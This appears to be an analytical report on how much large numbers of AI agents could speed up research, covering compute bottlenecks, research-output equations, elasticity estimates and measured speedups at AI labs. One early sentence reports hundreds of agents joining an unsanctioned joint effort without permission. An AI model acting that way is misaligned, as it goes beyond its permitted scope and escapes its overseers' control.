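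In other cases, the agents are short of equipment. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes more than a thousand simultaneous agent sessions that wrote and tested programs for GPUs. Early on, about five tests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time, because each test reserved its GPU during slow preparations that didn't need it. After the developers reorganised the testing and made other changes, the same GPUs evaluated 3.6 times as many programs an hour. Adding agents before these changes would probably have lengthened the queue, but the developers have not yet tested this by varying the number of agents.

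AI agents can also form large groups without permission. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned joint effort in July 2026. This is evidence of spontaneous cooperation, but it doesn't measure how much more the agents achieved together than they would have separately.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest group of agents so far to produce a major result. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations that describe flowing fluids allow a smooth flow to break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents proved in about 88 hours that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

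OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem after about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them on to the others.

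The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. In the centralised groups that Kim and colleagues tested, agents sent one for roughly every 450 tokens. The mathematical agents could therefore devote far more of their effort to the problem, which may be one reason such a large group wasn't overwhelmed by its own messages. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, 130 billion tokens would equal 65 to 650 years of one person's work, though nobody knows whether that rate applies to a different model doing mathematics. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

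It is unclear how much the size of the group mattered. OpenAI did not report trying the same problem with fewer agents. The model was new and much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so a hundred agents might have found the proof a little later, or 10,000 copies of an older model might never have found it. A proof that a computer can check is also a nearly ideal task for a large group.

### The comparison that is still missing

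No experiment has compared thousands of agents with an equally large human organisation. Zhan and colleagues compared large groups of agents with smaller ones, and Kim and colleagues compared small groups with a single agent. Even comparisons that involve only agents rarely include large groups. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on one problem, but its published data on how groups perform at security-related tasks cover only groups of up to 16 agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that few studies of software development jointly measure the number of agents, the cost of coordination and the quality of the work.

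A comparison with human programmers would be expensive but possible. At $75 an hour, hiring 1,000 of them for the six hours that the Microsoft agents had would cost $450,000. Making the comparison fair would be harder. A thousand strangers would spend much of the six hours getting organised, so the agents might win mainly because they started with a working system for sharing code. An established software company would be a better opponent, but its advantages would show only over months, on a product that real customers use. The organisers would also have to decide how much human direction to allow the agents, since people set the goals in all of these experiments and repeatedly steered the work on the Navier–Stokes proof.

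## How much faster would research go with many more minds?

A thousandfold increase in researchers could speed up discovery by a factor of 178 or only about 6, depending on how much of their work overlaps. The gain would be smaller still if they ran short of equipment or computing. Forecasters expect a larger population to matter most in research, because everyone can use a discovery once one person has made it.

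Economists usually describe research with a short equation:

new ideas per year = c × Nᵃ × Aᵇ

N is the number of researchers, A is existing knowledge and c is a constant. Economists measure A with proxies such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. They usually set the exponent a below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If b is 1, a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year. If b is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the same number of researchers improve it by a smaller percentage each year.

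With a thousand times as many researchers, discovery goes 178 times as fast if a is 0.75, 32 times as fast if a is 0.5, and 5.6 times as fast if a is 0.25. These values are only illustrative.

The speed-up also fades if ideas get harder to find. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and a technology has been improving by 10% a year. With a thousand times as many researchers, it improves 32 times as fast at first, but the rate falls back to 10% after about 19 years, when the technology is a thousand times as good. At a steady 10% a year, that much progress would have taken about 70 years.

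### What history suggests

The economist Michael Kremer looked for the effect of population on technological progress over a million years in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He reasoned that more people have more ideas, and that before modern times better technology fed more people. Population should therefore have grown faster as it got larger, which it did until the second half of the twentieth century.

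Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, technology was most advanced in the largest region, which comprised Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. But the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population. The changes were also too slow to show what a sudden thousandfold increase in the number of minds would do.

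Modern research gives better evidence that ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, and a thousandfold increase would sustain that growth for about 130 years.

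The way researchers are organised matters as well as their number. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a work as disruptive if later works cited it without citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas, even when the same person had worked in both. Citations are an imperfect record of influence, but the result suggests that an operator with a million machine researchers might do better to divide them into many small teams. If the machines are copies that think alike, those teams could still end up with similar ideas.

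### Copies compete with experiments

For research on AI itself, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is realistic to consider. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, and it does not cover the resources these researchers would use for experiments.

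AI researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, which takes computing. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories are short of computing for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that work on Gemini models would go about five times as fast with ten times the computing. That implies an exponent of 0.7 for computing. If ten times as much of everything would make the work ten times as fast, the exponent for researchers is 0.3, and a thousand times as many researchers with the same computing would make it only eight times as fast. These figures rest on one person's guess, but they show how a shortage of computing lowers the exponent for researchers.

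Machine researchers add to the shortage because they run on the same chips as the experiments. Suppose research output is the square root of copies × experiments, and a laboratory divides 100 units of computing between them. An even split gives an output of 50. If the laboratory uses 90 units for copies, it has 80% more researchers than with an even split, but output falls to 30.

Inference Magazine concludes that a laboratory should run copies only if their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. OpenAI has chosen differently, and reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The share itself isn't public, so it may still be small.

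OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. It also reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August under new security rules. In the week after the rules took effect, one group of training experiments used 59% less computing on Astra-class models, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than they had computing to run.

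Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more. By Amdahl's argument, if training takes up half of a project's time, extra researchers can at most double the project's speed. The speed of biology research depends largely on how quickly cells and patients respond. Amodei, as quoted in Inference Magazine, imagines millions of fast AI copies and expects them to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up.

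### Can better ideas replace experiments?

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that automating AI research might cause one. Critics replied that the need to run experiments would soon limit progress. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, low enough to stop such an explosion early if AI research works the same way.

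Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson's reply, puts the objection into a formula. With C for computing and N for the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today:

speed of progress = (½ × Cᵖ + ½ × Nᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table keeps C at 1. Its last column gives Forethought's ceilings, and the middle column applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in thinking.

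| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Speed with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 13 times | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, because with unlimited expert thinking, researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every program more efficient. Economists have also measured the elasticity only where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so applying it to a thousandfold change is risky. Their estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median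 guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

Davidson's most direct argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Critics respond that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even as the number of experiments the world had enough computing to run at that scale fell.

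That reply shows that large experiments weren't the only source of progress, but not that laboratories could do without them. Many more researchers joined the field in the same decade and may have compensated for the shortage. Davidson himself gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, in which better software would achieve as much in less than a year, without new hardware, as multiplying the computing used for training by 100,000.

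Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using wages, computing prices, staff numbers and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories use much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, computing can easily replace employees and vice versa. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that computing hardly limits research.

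Whitfill and Wu then supposed that the important input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and the estimate fell to about zero. On that view, a million extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments. The data are too limited to show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024.

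We could choose between the two versions by testing how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If they predict it well, thinking can replace a lot of computing. Good judgement about which experiments to run would also reduce the computing needed. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

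### When research produces more researchers

AI research can increase N as well as A. If a better algorithm halves the computing that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. When copies do all the research, N therefore grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

new ideas per year = constant × Aᵃ⁺ᵇ

Progress then speeds up by itself if a + b is greater than 1 and gradually slows if it is less. This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement.

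Chan and colleagues used historical estimates for three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for a and about −0.01 for b. These add up to 1.39, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

But a value of 1.40 for a is hard to believe, because it implies that a thousand times as many researchers would work about 16,000 times as fast. The estimate probably attributes to researchers progress that came from hardware, because computing grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their calculation leaves out limits on computing and data. In two of the three areas, the statistical uncertainty also includes values at which progress would slow. If a were 0.75 and b stayed the same, progress would slow,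 although refitting the data with a lower a would also change b.

Other estimates also vary widely. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Tasks that only people can do could hold back research, as they hold back output in the economic models. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets each chip do more research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out limits on experiments, and those limits could stop research from accelerating even if machines could do every task.

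Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful each new model has to be for progress to accelerate without more people or computing. They measured ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On their assumptions, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They estimated the actual gain at no more than 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

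The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, but they also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold is about 7%, and the 9% gain would exceed it. However, they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, so the true figure could be below either threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

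An acceleration might also be brief. If a program already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, for example, further research can at most double its speed on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, such agents have mostly picked the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easier improvements.

METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, according to The Decoder. Human contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. METR gave the AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small further improvements. The human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so having more agents might still help by allowing more ideas to be tried.

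### How much faster is AI research so far?

AI companies have measured large increases in research activity, but much smaller increases in research progress. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Until June, the agents had worked less than the staff. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would be like having 4.1 times as many research staff. By the research equation, that would make research about twice as fast if a is 0.5, and 1.4 times as fast if a is 0.25.

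An agent's day of work is probably worth less than a person's. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so agents can't be the only cause. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

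At Anthropic, AI systems led 26% of research and development work by August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. If people had to do the remaining 74% at their old speed, Amdahl's formula implies that the work could go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of that remaining work, so the real speedup could be larger. But people still have to check the results, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained twofold acceleration.

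Staff surveys give higher figures but are less reliable. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Respondents may also overlook time spent correcting an agent, or count work they would not otherwise have done.

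A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly assigning more agents to some research teams and more computing to others, then comparing the improvements they find. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates imply very different results. If thinking can easily replace computing, the teams with more agents should keep making progress, but if it can't, they should soon be limited by how many experiments they can run. The test would use some of the computing the laboratory needs for its next model.
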